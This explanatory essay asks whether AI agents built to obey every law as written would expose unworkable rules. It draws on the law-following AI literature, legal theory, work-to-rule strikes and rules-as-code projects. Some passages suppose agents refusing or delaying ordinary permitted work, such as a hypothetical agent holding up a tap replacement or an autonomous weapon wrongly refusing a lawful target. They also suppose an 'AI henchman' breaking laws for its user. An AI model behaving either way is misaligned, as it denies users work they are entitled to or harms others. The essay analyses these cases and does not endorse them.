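# Would AI agents that strictly obey the law expose unworkable rules and get them repealed?

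## What would it mean for an AI agent to obey the law strictly?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user by taking actions, such as filing a form, hiring a contractor or moving money. Because these actions can break the law, some legal scholars have proposed *law-following AI*: AI agents designed to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out legal ones. These scholars mainly have crime and abuse of government power in mind, but their proposal also bears on the older problem of legislatures leaving rules in force that people routinely break and officials seldom enforce. If agents that refuse to break such rules took over much everyday work, lawmakers might discover the problems the rules cause and repeal them, or the rules might stay and burden users.

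O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues make the case for law-following agents in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article in the *Fordham Law Review*. They consider an agent that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, though they grant that a statute would probably need a less demanding definition. Earlier writers tended to imagine programmers translating a short list of legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI progress has made that picture outdated, because models can now read statutes and case law in ordinary language and search for the rules that apply. They therefore propose giving agents a general disposition to follow the law instead of a fixed list of commands. This matters for everyday rules because an agent that can look up a town's whole building code might find an obscure clause that a program with a dozen hard-coded prohibitions would never encounter.

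### Obedience by design and obedience from fear

O'Keefe and colleagues compare two kinds of agent, both loyal to the user. The first, which they call an *AI henchman*, treats the law as a set of risks. It obeys when a violation could bring its user a fine, a lawsuit or bad publicity, and otherwise breaks the law whenever that helps the user. Their human example is a drug smuggler who carefully obeys traffic laws because a police stop would be far worse for him than a slower drive. The second, a law-following agent, refuses to break the law even when nobody would find out.

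The contrast has a history in legal philosophy. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. described a "bad man" who studies the law only to predict what will happen to him if he breaks it. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart described an "internal point of view", in which a person takes the rule itself as a guide to conduct. Someone can do this without thinking the rule is good, so an agent modelled on this attitude would obey bad rules along with good ones. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an AI system can have the attitude. Their argument requires only that the system behave as if it did, which developers can aim for.

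They prefer design to punishment partly because an AI agent has no liberty or career to lose. The threat of punishment can influence an AI henchman only through its user, and only weakly when that user is a government with legal immunity.

Suppose a town requires a permit to replace a kitchen tap, and the permit costs $40 and takes three weeks. Hardly anybody applies, and the building inspector acts only when a neighbour complains. Holmes's bad man would weigh the odds of being caught and change the tap on Saturday. Most householders would also skip the permit, many without knowing the rule exists. A henchman would book the plumber for Saturday without a permit. A law-following agent would apply for the permit and wait, provided it had read the code and counted this rule among the laws it must follow.

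The last of these is *strict compliance*, which means obeying a rule as written every time it applies, whether or not anyone would enforce it. People who obey out of fear comply less when a penalty becomes less likely, but an agent designed to obey would comply just as much if the town dismissed its inspector.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not expect the market to produce law-following agents on its own. Every law-following constraint makes an agent less useful to its user, and many ordinary people might not mind an agent that broke the law in small ways for them. They therefore discuss ways governments could enforce law-following, such as liability for those who deploy agents willing to break the law for them, proof of law-following before an agent may work in a sensitive role, and chips that will not run uncertified agents.

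### How much law, and how strictly

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to comply rigorously with central parts of constitutional and criminal law, and with basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs). An agent that held up a kitchen tap for three weeks would go well beyond what they ask for. They think the case is strongest where agents stand in for government officials, and say they are unsure about other settings. They care much more that an agent refrain from murder than from jaywalking, and write that requiring obedience to literally every law "may very well be overly burdensome".

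O'Keefe and colleagues think an agent probably should not always avoid actions that it predicts may be unlawful, at least for some laws. One reason is that it can be hard to predict how a law applies to a given set of facts. Another comes from the legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt, whom they quote as saying that officials adopt some rules that neither the drafters nor the enforcers expect anyone to enforce in full, because broad rules are easier to draft and administer. The tap permit could easily be a rule of this kind. Perhaps the council worried about botched replumbing and wrote "any alteration" to avoid listing exceptions. Citing the legal scholar Bart Custers, O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience in order to evolve.

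These concessions carry some weight because they come from the proposal's own advocates. They also mean that the article shouldn't be read as a plan for exposing bad rules. The argument that strictly obedient agents would expose such rules applies the article's proposed agent to laws that its authors were inclined to leave out.

### Automated compliance and perfect enforcement

Scholars raised the same worries at a three-day workshop on the proposal in Cambridge in August 2025, attended by more than forty people from law, computer science and related fields. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises the discussion. It does not present the discussion as a consensus, and many sessions were designed to look for weaknesses, so it is better evidence of which problems specialists take seriously than of how large those problems are.

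*Selective enforcement* means that officials apply a rule to some violations and ignore others. This leaves an *enforcement gap*, the difference between what a rule says and what people have to do in practice. *Perfect enforcement* means that someone prevents or punishes every violation, which closes the gap. Law-following agents would close it without inspectors or fines, because they would never commit the violation.

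In the proceedings, O'Keefe and colleagues treat automated compliance as similar to perfect enforcement, and they apply scholars' warnings about perfect enforcement to it. Drivers who support the traffic laws, for example, may still resent being punished for every breach. On a larger scale, authorities enforce the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, selectively. Comprehensive automated monitoring of the internet could lead to its rarely enforced provisions being applied widely, including in places where legislators never intended them to apply so aggressively. O'Keefe and colleagues think agents should probably not be perfectly obedient, at least for many laws.

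The workshop proceedings also raise a difficulty with the words "as written". An agent needs some method for deciding what a law requires. It could be textualist and follow the law's words, or purposivist and read those words in light of the law's aim. A purposivist agent might conclude that the council never meant the rule to cover kitchen taps and book the plumber for Saturday. That would please the householder, but the council would learn nothing about its rule. For agents to expose bad rules, they would therefore have to be closer to textualist than purposivist.

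The 2025 article also considers having the agent predict how a court would decide. This ties the agent to a human authority, provided that the agent is not allowed to count on bribing the judge or hiding the evidence. The method works poorly for rules that seldom reach a court. The article's example is many of the rules that bind the executive branch, and a permit rule that nobody litigates would pose much the same problem. If the agent instead relies on its own reading of the law, it may reach a radically unorthodox view and act on it.

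Agents can also err towards refusal. AI developers already have to avoid "overrefusal", where a model declines harmless requests, and the opposite fault, where it helps with destructive ones. The proceedings include a military example, in which an autonomous weapon wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers relying on it. The stakes are usually lower in civilian life, but a user who is refused may not be able to tell whether the rule is bad or the agent has misread it.

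AI models misread the law less often than they used to. The proceedings illustrate this with law school exam results from two OpenAI models, both now old. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, and o3 earned several A+ grades in spring 2025.

### What developers tell their models now

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec combines a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override with a larger set of defaults that they can. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions, and they require models to avoid behaviour that could violate laws.

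OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, lists as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority among instructions essentially unchanged. But he found that the top-level rules now put less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on not exposing private information or "violating applicable laws". He thought this change was for the worse, though he said most of the key elements remain. He also reports a new note that GPT, as OpenAI now calls the model, should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden part.

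OpenAI places lawbreaking among the concerns of its highest-level rules, which is closer to law-following AI than a sceptic might expect but still far from strict compliance with all law. OpenAI wrote in March that it imposes rules that could limit intellectual freedom only when it believes them necessary, and Constantin reports that most of the Spec's rules remain defaults after the rewrite. The rewrite also moves away from literalism because, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to exercise good judgment where specific instructions run out. On Mowshowitz's reading, when a user is about to do something foolish, the model should warn the user and then let them decide.

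OpenAI acknowledged in March, and again in October, that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. Users still have their own legal duties. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, describe the company's rules as "no substitute for legal requirements".

Anthropic gives its Claude models a constitution, and Mowshowitz contrasts that document's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. Good character may well include respect for the law, but it does not obviously include waiting three weeks for a tap. An agent that always obeys every law as written is therefore a hypothetical future agent, not something these companies now offer.

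### The argument that agents would expose bad rules

Suppose all the same that such agents became common. The hopeful argument then runs in five steps.

1. Many rules are unworkable for anyone who obeys them in full. An *unworkable rule* is one that people cannot obey in full, or can obey only at a cost far above its benefit. Part of that cost is *paperwork cost*, the effort of finding, reading, documenting and reporting under the rule. The rest is *conduct cost*, what people lose by doing what the rule demands, such as driving slower or waiting for a permit. For the tap, the application form is a paperwork cost and three weeks of dripping are a conduct cost.

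2. Lawbreaking and selective enforcement hide this. Hardly anyone in the town waits the three weeks, so hardly anyone complains to the council about the wait.

3. Agents would obey in full and at scale. Householders would hand such errands to agents, and the agents would all apply for the permit. Human habits vary from street to street, whereas copies of one agent would tend to treat the same rule alike. O'Keefe and colleagues see a danger in that uniformity, since a single judge's ruling could alter the conduct of every law-following agent at once, and they suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges hear such disputes first.

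4. People would see the cost and blame the rule. Thousands of householders would now be waiting, each with an agent able to name the clause responsible, and their annoyance would settle on the council.

5. Lawmakers would respond by *pruning*, which means repealing, narrowing or simplifying rules already in force.

Each step depends on the one before it, so the process stops if any step fails. For example, if householders blamed the agent's developer, the developer would be under pressure to make the agent less strict, and the council could carry on as before.

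The rival prediction is that, with the same agents, the permit would stay in force. On this view the more likely result is *entrenchment*, in which a rule becomes harder to remove because people and firms have adapted to it. Agents would fill in the form in seconds, and the kind of cheap automated compliance that O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier have written about would remove much of the irritation that might have led to repeal. The three-week wait would remain. The town would get used to the income from the $40 fees, and plumbers would plan their work around the permit office. Users would face refusals, fees and delays, and some would look for a less scrupulous agent. If an influential group objected loudly enough, the council could grant it an *exemption*, which allows some actors not to follow a rule that stays in force for everyone else. Licensed plumbers might get one, while householders would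 still have to apply.

Both predictions have permit applications soaring in the first year. They differ over what the council does next.

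## How do lawbreaking and selective enforcement hide what rules cost?

The first two steps of the hopeful argument, that many rules are unworkable and that lawbreaking hides this, could be true even if nobody builds a strictly obedient agent. The invented example of a tap permit makes both easy to believe. But the real rules that people routinely break vary, and some work roughly as their drafters hoped.

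### Five kinds of rule that people break

A rule may be contradictory or impossible to follow, but clean examples are hard to find because courts tend to settle on a reading that people can obey. The U.S. Supreme Court came close to producing one in *Kovacs v. Cooper* (1949), the appeal of a man convicted under a Trenton, New Jersey, ordinance against sound trucks, which carry loudspeakers through the streets. Most of the justices thought the ordinance banned every amplifier on a vehicle, while a minority thought it banned only "loud and raucous" ones. That minority and two of the other justices upheld the conviction. Justice Wiley Rutledge protested in dissent that nobody could tell what Kovacs was guilty of. Anyone with a sound truck in Trenton could still have obeyed by never switching it on, but would have given up speech that the narrower reading allowed.

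Other rules are easy to obey once but far too burdensome for everyone to obey every time. Online copyright is one example. On a strict view, a fan who makes a Harry Potter site using names and pictures from the series needs the owner's permission, and so do the makers of countless similar pages. In The Taper's *Bob Schwartz on The Demise Of Copyright Toleration* (2018), a veteran copyright lawyer argues that copyright works largely through toleration, because owners cannot enforce every outcome the law might produce and people could not endure them all.

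Officials also write some rules more broadly than they mean them, expecting the police or inspectors to use judgment. Greenawalt (1985), in *The Natural Duty to Obey the Law*, gives the example of a 55 mph speed limit. A court would rightly hold that driving at 58 breaks it, yet legislators may hope that the police will stop only drivers going faster than 65. Greenawalt also imagines a sober driver at four in the morning who is wondering whether to break a 30 mph limit, because she thinks any sober driver could safely go faster at that hour. A limit that exempted her would have to mention the time, the traffic and the state of the driver, and officers would have to prove each of them.

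A rule can become obsolete when its original purpose disappears. In 1907, adultery was the only ground for divorce in New York, and legislators made it a crime because they hoped to reduce divorces. The state added other grounds in the 1960s, but adultery remained a crime until 2024. Prosecutors hardly ever charged anyone with it.

Finally, some rules are merely unpopular. A federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to use a computer service to move obscene material across state lines. In *The laws we are allowed to break and why* (2007), the Columbia law professor Tim Wu suggests that on a plain reading of this law most American men may be felons, and he cites surveys in which 70 percent of men admitted to visiting pornographic sites. His reading probably overstates the number of felons, because courts treat only some pornography as obscene, but the surveys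 suggest that a great many people ignore the ban.

### Which of these are defects

Three of these rules are unworkable, or nearly so. The Trenton ordinance was nearly unworkable because nobody could be sure what it covered. Copyright is unworkable for fan sites because of the number of permissions they would need, and New York's adultery law was unworkable because it had outlived its purpose. A legislature should want to fix all three, though not always by repeal. Trenton could have specified which loudspeakers it meant. Abolishing copyright would be a poor remedy for fan sites because it still helps authors earn a living. Wu (2008) notes in *Tolerated Use* that earlier waves of mass infringement usually ended in compulsory licensing, which lets people use a work without the owner's consent if they pay a set fee.

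The obscenity ban is different because most people could obey it tomorrow at no expense. People's values determine whether they think the result would justify the loss of liberty and pleasure, and a voter who supports the ban would deny that it has any defect. Many people also dislike paying taxes, and some evade them, but that does not show that the tax code is unworkable.

The 55 mph limit is the hardest example to classify. *Rule Porousness and Design*, a 2008 *Harvard Law Review* article, compares porous rules, which people sometimes break, with tailored rules, which fit the intended conduct more closely. It treats the choice between them as partly about cost and effectiveness, and partly about competing ideas of democracy and the rule of law. A porous speed limit may serve a state well for decades, but it becomes a defect if officials abuse their discretion or if somebody starts obeying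 it strictly.

### Why legislators hear so little about it

In a 2007 series for the online magazine Slate, Wu explains tolerated lawbreaking as a response to political failure. When legislatures cannot adapt to social change or agree on a compromise, officials stop enforcing the old law but leave it on the books. This relieves the old law's burden on the people who would otherwise have pressed for a new one.

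Wu's work on copyright shows how that can happen. He uses "tolerated use" for uses that technically infringe copyright but that the owners put up with. Slate's *Tolerated Use* describes how lawyers for Warner Bros. sent threatening letters in 2001 to teenagers who ran Harry Potter fan sites. One of them, 16-year-old Heather Lawver, set up a site to fight back. By the time Wu wrote, owners left most of the fan sites alone but still pursued erotic ones and large ones that sold unauthorised merchandise.

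The episode gives some support to both sides. Strict enforcement provoked organised protest, as the hopeful argument predicts. But the protesters got relief from the owners, who relaxed enforcement, while Congress left fan sites as illegal as before. After hearing Wu give a talk on the subject, the Stanford law professor Lawrence Lessig asked why anyone should accept tolerated use when they could press for a law that plainly permits fan art. Wu more modestly proposes a "copyright no action policy", under which an owner would announce in advance which infringing uses it will not pursue.

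The best-known explanation for criminal law comes from the American legal scholar William Stuntz, whose *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001) argues that legislators risk little by defining crimes too broadly, because prosecutors decide whom to charge. Suppose a state legislator wants to be seen doing something about a local nuisance and words the new offence so broadly that it also covers a good deal of harmless behaviour. Voters who hate the nuisance are pleased. People who engage in the harmless behaviour have grounds to object but little reason to bother, since a prosecutor with limited staff and perhaps an election to win is unlikely to charge them. Prosecutors like the broad wording too, because a wider choice of charges makes convictions and guilty pleas easier to get.

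Stuntz concludes that prosecutors are the criminal justice system's real lawmakers, and that anyone who reads a criminal code to learn what sends people to prison will be seriously misled. Huigens (2002) replies in *What Is and Is Not Pathological in Criminal Law* that the trend Stuntz describes is either not pathological or pathological for a reason Stuntz ignores, though Huigens does not defend the trend. Stuntz's account also concerns crimes, and breaking most everyday rules is not a crime. Outside criminal law, the account applies best to offices that resemble a prosecutor's, such as a building department whose inspector chooses which complaints to follow up.

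If legislators face little political backlash over a broad rule because officials apply it to few people, they should face more when it applies to everyone. Justice Robert Jackson made a version of this argument in *Railway Express Agency v. New York*, which the Supreme Court decided on the same day as the Trenton case. New York City had banned advertising vehicles from its streets but let firms advertise their own business on their delivery vehicles. Railway Express ran about 1,900 trucks in the city and sold space on their sides. The city prosecuted it over posters for Camel cigarettes, a circus and a radio station. The company argued that other firms' advertisements were no more distracting than its own would be, but the Court upheld the ban.

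Jackson agreed with the result and wrote separately about equality. He thought the best practical protection against arbitrary government was to make officials impose on everyone whatever they impose on a minority. Officials who can pick out a few people escape the "political retribution" that would follow if they burdened many. He pointed out that a ban on all vehicle advertising would have brought New York into conflict with powerful interests, including some big newspapers, which advertised on their own trucks.

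Selective enforcement, like a written exemption, lets officials avoid complaints from people who could cause political trouble. New York exempted newspapers in the text of its regulation. The town's tap permit rule applies to everyone, but the inspector enforces it against almost no one. *Rule Porousness and Design* adds that some people are generally more likely than others to break a given rule. Those who obey the tap permit rule may mostly be cautious or well-informed people, along with a few plumbers who could lose their licences.

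Jackson's argument is the best theoretical support for the hopeful view, but it is about passing rules. He wrote that a city would need much clearer justification to enact a general ban. A rule already in force stays until somebody does the work of removing it, and Jackson did not claim that applying a rule to everyone would be enough to make that happen. His evidence was also informal, since he appealed to what anyone could see from the sidewalks of New York.

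### What full compliance does to the bill

Lawbreaking can greatly shrink the visible cost of a rule. Suppose a rule applies once a year to each of a million people and costs $40 each time somebody obeys it, counting both the paperwork and the conduct it requires. If 5% of them comply, 50,000 people bear a total cost of $2 million. Full compliance with the same rule would raise the total to $40 million and give twenty times as many people a reason to write to their representative.

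Selective enforcement adds a little to the smaller figure. If 950,000 people break a rule, and inspectors catch one in a thousand and fine each person they catch $500, 950 people pay $475,000 in total. They may well be angry, but a legislator can answer that they broke the law.

At 5% compliance, lawbreakers avoid the other $38 million, so nobody pays it. Their lawbreaking hides only how much the rule would cost if everyone obeyed it as written.

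The example so far includes only costs. A rule usually also does more good when people obey it more often, and whether full compliance makes it look better or worse depends on how the benefit grows with compliance. The table uses the same $40 cost with four invented patterns of benefit.

| Benefit of the rule (invented) | Net result at 5% compliance | Net result at full compliance |
|---|---|---|
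| $10 each time somebody obeys | $1.5 million loss | $30 million loss |
| $60 each time somebody obeys | $1 million gain | $20 million gain |
| $100 in each of 50,000 risky cases, where people already obey, and $2 in each of the rest | $3 million gain | $33.1 million loss |
| Nothing until nearly everyone obeys, then $100 million in total | $2 million loss | $60 million gain |

The hopeful argument relies on cases like the top row, where the rule always cost more than it was worth and full compliance makes the loss too big to overlook. In the next row, the visible cost rises just as steeply, from $2 million to $40 million, but the rule is a good one that too few people had been following. A legislature that looked only at complaints about the $40 would find it hard to tell the two rules apart.

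The row with the risky cases might fit the tap permit. Suppose people already apply for permits when they reroute a gas pipe or rebuild a bathroom, but skip them for taps. The rule then produces most of its benefit at 5% compliance, and the remaining 950,000 permits would cost $38 million and produce $1.9 million of benefit. The rule yields a modest net gain because people break it when they replace taps, and full compliance would turn that gain into a large loss.

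The bottom row resembles Greenawalt's pollution example. Peter knows that a river can absorb his secret discharge without harm, but that it would suffer if everyone who found it convenient did the same. Such rules can look useless while compliance is poor and turn out to be very valuable once nearly everyone complies. Greenawalt also warns that people tend to underestimate the harm in things they want to do. Householders who are sure that their plumbing is one of the $2 cases will sometimes be wrong.

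### How wide the gap can be

Speed limits are among the few rules whose enforcement gap has been measured on a large scale. *Past the limit* (Waymo, 2023) reports the speeds of other traffic that the company's driverless cars recorded in San Francisco and Phoenix over ten weekdays in May 2023. The cars collected over a million speed observations from hundreds of thousands of vehicles. Waymo grouped the observations by posted limit, using roads with limits of 25, 30, 35 and 45 mph in Phoenix but only 25 and 30 mph in San Francisco, which has few faster roads.

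Drivers exceeded the limit between 27% and 47% of the time, depending on the road's speed limit, and exceeded it by more than 5 mph between 7% and 21% of the time. Waymo recorded some vehicles going more than 25 mph over the limit on every type of road.

These percentages describe moments of driving, so they do not show what share of drivers ever speed. Cars crawling through heavy traffic also count as obeying the limit, so the share of speeding was presumably higher among drivers free to choose their speed. Waymo left out temporary limits, such as those in construction zones, because it thought they were too uncommon to change the results. The company has a commercial interest in the subject because it designs its cars to follow speed limits. Still, the figures suggest that people do not have to obey posted limits in practice.

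The difference between the two sets of figures suggests that much of the speeding was by only a few miles per hour, the margin that Greenawalt thought officials might mean to allow. A calculation by Waymo suggests that even this margin can be dangerous. In it, two cars brake hard for an object in the road after the same reaction time of 0.7 seconds. The car travelling at 30 mph stops just short of the object, after 86 feet, while the car travelling at 35 mph hits it at 20.8 mph. An extra 5 mph therefore does no damage on most trips but a good deal on a few, so drivers could easily think it harmless. Stricter compliance would make trips take longer and would also prevent some injuries, and a count of speeding drivers cannot show which effect matters more.

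### When the gap is the policy

Some critics would treat everyday practice as the real rule. The hopeful argument depends on the opposite view, that the real rule is the written one and practice disguises it. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, a commenter called jerf compares three ways of running a 55 mph limit. A town can put up a sign and do nothing more, send out a police officer now and then, or have a robot enforce the limit to the exact mile per hour. Jerf regards these as three completely different policies, even though the wording of the law is the same. Legislators wrote centuries of law knowing, at least in the back of their minds, that enforcement was expensive, so making it cheap and exact changes the policy without a vote.

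A post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2004) describes driving at a steady 73 mph in a 65 mph zone, past three or four patrol cars that did not react. The driver would have felt wronged by a ticket at 73 but not by one at 95, and concludes that law is more than what the state says it is. One motorist's sense of fairness proves little about the law, but it fits Greenawalt's more careful argument. He thinks it unrealistic to say that the law seriously demands obedience at the outer edge of a rule when neither officials nor citizens expect it, and he finds a moral duty to obey there implausible. *Un-Laws* (2007), a short post on the Canadian legal site Slaw, quotes Wu as calling widespread tolerance of lawbreaking messy and hypocritical but a critical part of how the American legal system functions.

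If this is right, strictly obedient agents would change such a rule instead of revealing it. The $33.1 million loss in the table would be real, and householders would be right to resent it, but it would come from a policy nobody had chosen.

The people who replied to jerf reasonably answered that an unwritten policy has problems of its own. When the police decide which speeders to stop, they are in effect making law, and they can make it unfairly. One person cites studies that link traffic enforcement to the driver's race. Another argues that legislators should rethink any law that causes problems when officials always enforce it, for instance by raising the speed limit. These replies support writing the real policy down, but they don't show that the written rule was the real policy all along.

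The objection is strong for speed limits, where legislators, police and drivers may roughly agree on how far over the limit drivers can go. It is weak for the Trenton ordinance, because no city plans for judges to disagree about what it has made a crime. It is also weak for New York's adultery law, which had lost its purpose decades before it was repealed. Copyright falls in between, because the owners who tolerate fan sites did not write the statute and can change their minds at any time.

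The council may have required a permit for "any alteration" years ago, tap replacements included, and never thought about it again. Or it may have wanted its inspector to be able to stop a dangerous job without arguing over definitions, and trusted him to leave taps alone. In that case, the council would learn from a surge in tap applications only that agents were reading the rule more literally than it intended. It might still write an exception for taps into the rule once the applications piled up, but it would have had the policy it wanted until the agents arrived.

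## Would full compliance show which rules are unworkable?

A surge in tap applications would show the council that something had changed. The hopeful argument also requires the council to conclude that the permit rule was at fault, and not the agents, the plumbers or its own slow permit office. People have sometimes deliberately obeyed rules to the letter, or written them into software that could not deviate from them, and observers did not always blame the rule.

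### Workers who obey every rule

*Work-to-rule* is a labour tactic in which employees slow their employer down by following every workplace rule exactly. It succeeds only where normal output depends on people skipping some rules, so it is the closest thing to a historical test of strict compliance.

In July 1968 the newly formed American Professional Air Traffic Controllers Organization told its members to keep aircraft as far apart as the federal manual required. Controllers at busy airports had been letting planes fly closer together to keep up with traffic, so long delays followed. The association called the campaign Operation Air Safety and complained that the government employed too few controllers. That October, Congress approved better overtime pay for them, and from 1969 the Federal Aviation Administration capped hourly flights at five crowded airports. The minimum distances stayed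 in force, probably rightly. The delays had exposed a shortage of controllers and airport space, but anyone who blamed the distances would have concluded that planes should fly closer together.

British rail unions worked to rule in the spring of 1972 during a pay dispute. The government took them to court, and in *Secretary of State for Employment v ASLEF* the Court of Appeal held that the workers were breaking their contracts. Lord Denning, one of the judges, thought that employees had to read the rulebook reasonably and could not use it to wreck the service. The dispute ended in June with a pay rise, but the rulebook did not get any shorter.

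In both disputes the people in charge paid the workers and left the rules alone, even though an employer can change a workplace rule far more easily than a legislature can change a statute. The workers wanted money or more colleagues, and once they got them they could go back to skipping some of the rules. Agents that obey by design would have no pay claim to settle, so the delays would last until somebody changed either the rule or the agents. That supports the hopeful argument, but householders waiting for taps have nobody like a union to explain to the newspapers what is causing the delays.

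### One speed limit and 52 programs

The British judges had to decide what counted as obeying a rulebook, but a speed limit seems to leave less room for argument. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues presented an experiment in which 52 programmers each automated the enforcement of speed limits. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers, third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, had two weeks to write a program that would find violations and issue mock tickets. They worked with data on the limits and speed readings from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius. One group had to implement the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

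Beyer's *Can We Harness AI?* (2023) reports that the letter group issued 498 tickets for a single 66-minute drive, or one every eight seconds, while the intent group issued one ticket. The driver had rarely exceeded the 55 mph limit and never by more than 10 mph. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog, individual programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit.

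Much of that spread probably arose because speed limits don't specify how to count offences. The car's computer recorded speed continuously, so a driver who crept over the limit for a minute might have committed one offence or dozens. Lawmakers who pictured a police officer with a radar gun had no reason to say which. The students had no legal training and worked separately, so each of them had to choose. The instruction to "enforce the letter of the law" could therefore produce different programs, even for a rule as simple as a speed limit.

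An agent that obeys the limit instead of enforcing it avoids some of this difficulty, because a car that stays below 55 mph commits no offences for a court to count. But its designer still has to decide how far below the limit it should drive. The commuter's car went over the limit on hills even with the cruise control set exactly at it, so a designer determined never to break the rule might aim for 50. Passengers would then travel 5 mph slower because of the designer's safety margin, but they could easily blame the speed limit.

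When the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and she agreed only if she could add a secret exception for herself, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). Hartzog told Beyer that the researchers had concluded that enforcement should not be automated in a rush. The 498 tickets did not lead them to question the 55 mph limit. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) later argued that a government that automates one part of law enforcement should deliberately keep human judgment and inefficiency in the others, partly because lawmakers wrote many laws expecting officials to be lenient. A council that followed this advice would preserve the enforcement gap and leave its permit rule unchanged.

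### Turning statutes into programs

*Rules as code* means writing a law, or part of one, as a computer program. A program needs an instruction for every case it might have to handle, so people who write one soon find cases that the statute doesn't settle.

The *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report* describes how the Service Innovation Lab, a New Zealand government unit, brought tax officials, policy staff, legislative drafters and a software developer together for three weeks in early 2018 to try this on two statutes. Half the team took the Holidays Act 2003, which entitles employees to four weeks of paid annual leave but does not say how long a week is for somebody with irregular hours. Suppose a nurse works three long shifts one week and five short ones the next, then asks for a Tuesday off. Payroll software cannot record the leave without a figure for the fraction of a week she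 has used. The Act leaves her and her employer to agree on that figure, which the team thought placed unrealistic demands on employers.

The other half took the Rates Rebate Act 1973, which gives people on low incomes a discount on local property taxes. They found that the exchanges it requires between ratepayers, councils and central government were out of proportion to a maximum rebate of NZ$620 a year.

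Neither finding was surprising. The team chose the two statutes because officials already knew they caused trouble. Its brief did not include proposing changes, and when the Holidays Act group sketched a different way of organising leave, it left the draft out of the published report.

A later exercise on New Zealand's accident compensation law is better evidence that coding can find defects nobody knew about. Over six weeks of half-days in 2019, officials, drafters and developers translated some of the law's entitlements into plain rules and code. The Service Innovation Lab's *ACC Better Rules Collaboration report summary* (2019) reports that they found gaps in the law's logic that nobody had identified before. Drafters could close some of these themselves, while others needed further analysis. Closing the gaps could make the rules clearer but longer, although most of the team had expected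 a rewrite to produce fewer or shorter rules. If lawmakers respond to agents' difficulties in the same way, the statute may become better but longer, while advocates of pruning want it shorter.

Denis Merigoux and colleagues designed Catala, a programming language for legislation. In a 2021 paper, they described translating France's family benefit rules into Catala with the help of lawyers. The translation exposed a bug in the official implementation. The mistake was in the government's software rather than the statute, so the remedy was to correct the program.

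These projects were good at finding places where a law gave no answer or where software gave the wrong one, but they were less suited to finding rules that give a clear but bad answer. The tap permit, for example, would be easy to code. Any alteration to the plumbing needs a permit, and replacing a tap is an alteration, so replacing a tap needs a permit. The program would run without errors, and nothing in it would show that the permit wastes three weeks.

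### How New Zealand came to blame the Holidays Act

New Zealand's Parliament has since replaced the Holidays Act, which makes this the most encouraging of these cases for the hopeful argument. But coding did not uncover the problem. The *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) by MBIE, the ministry responsible for employment law, dates the discovery of widespread failures to 2014, four years before the three-week exercise. Officials first responded with guides, tools, audits and investigations, treating the failures largely as something employers could fix with more help and supervision. In 2018 the government appointed a taskforce of unions, employers and officials to recommend changes to the law. A later government accepted all 22 recommendations in 2021 but had not introduced a bill by the 2023 election.

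Meanwhile, employers kept miscalculating leave and owing back pay. The public health service estimated that it had miscalculated leave for about 220,000 current and former employees and paid out around NZ$961 million, a figure given in BusinessNZ's *End of a 20-year headache* (2026). Katherine Rich, the head of that employers' lobby, argued that when even the departments enforcing a law cannot follow it, the law is at fault. Her members would benefit from that conclusion, but her reasoning is sound within limits. One employer might miscalculate leave through carelessness, but the law is a more likely cause when large organisations with payroll departments and legal advice keep failing at the same task. MBIE reports that unions, businesses and successive governments all came to agree that the Act needed changing.

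They did not agree on what should replace it. According to the New Zealand Government's *Holidays Act headache finally over as leave reform delivered* (2026), employees earn annual and sick leave in hours under the new law, and employers pay for every type of leave at a single hourly rate. The country's trade union federation, CTU (2026), called the bill "unworkable" too and said it would reduce workers' entitlements. MBIE had conceded in its 2025 analysis that some people would get less leave or lower leave pay, and that it had run out of time for thorough payroll testing. Its disclosure statement, *Employment Leave Bill* (2026), records that a small group of payroll providers and lawyers commented on some of the draft provisions, but that the bill was not otherwise tested to make sure it was workable and complete.

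Parliament passed the bill in July 2026, twelve years after the failures became known. The new rules apply from 2028, and according to MBIE's *Holidays Act reform*, employers may not adopt them early. Until then, a law-following payroll agent would have to keep working out the length of a week under a statute Parliament had already voted to replace.

### Would anyone collect the refusals?

It took years to agree on a diagnosis of New Zealand's failures, partly because they occurred in many separate payrolls. Software used by many employers could bring such evidence together. In *Government-to-Robot Enforcement*, Morse (2019) calls automated systems that make legal decisions "compliance robots". Examples include software that prepares tax returns or records working hours. A firm translates the law into code once and sells the code to many customers, so a single line can settle the same legal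 question for millions of people. A government could examine that line instead of auditing the customers one by one.

Morse gives the example of timekeeping software that deducts scheduled breaks from hourly workers' time even when they work through those breaks. Two unpaid quarter-hours a day over 200 days at $10 an hour cost each worker $1,000 a year. If the mistake affected 10 million workers, they would lose $10 billion a year, but an ordinary lawsuit would recover only a small part of it. Morse imagines the government claiming the whole sum from the software's maker, who would either correct the code or charge customers more to cover the risk. Morse offers this as a thought experiment, not a recommendation. One objection is that the law might shift in the government's favour. Another is that people who avoid such software would also avoid the extra enforcement, and they may be disproportionately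 wealthy or lawbreakers.

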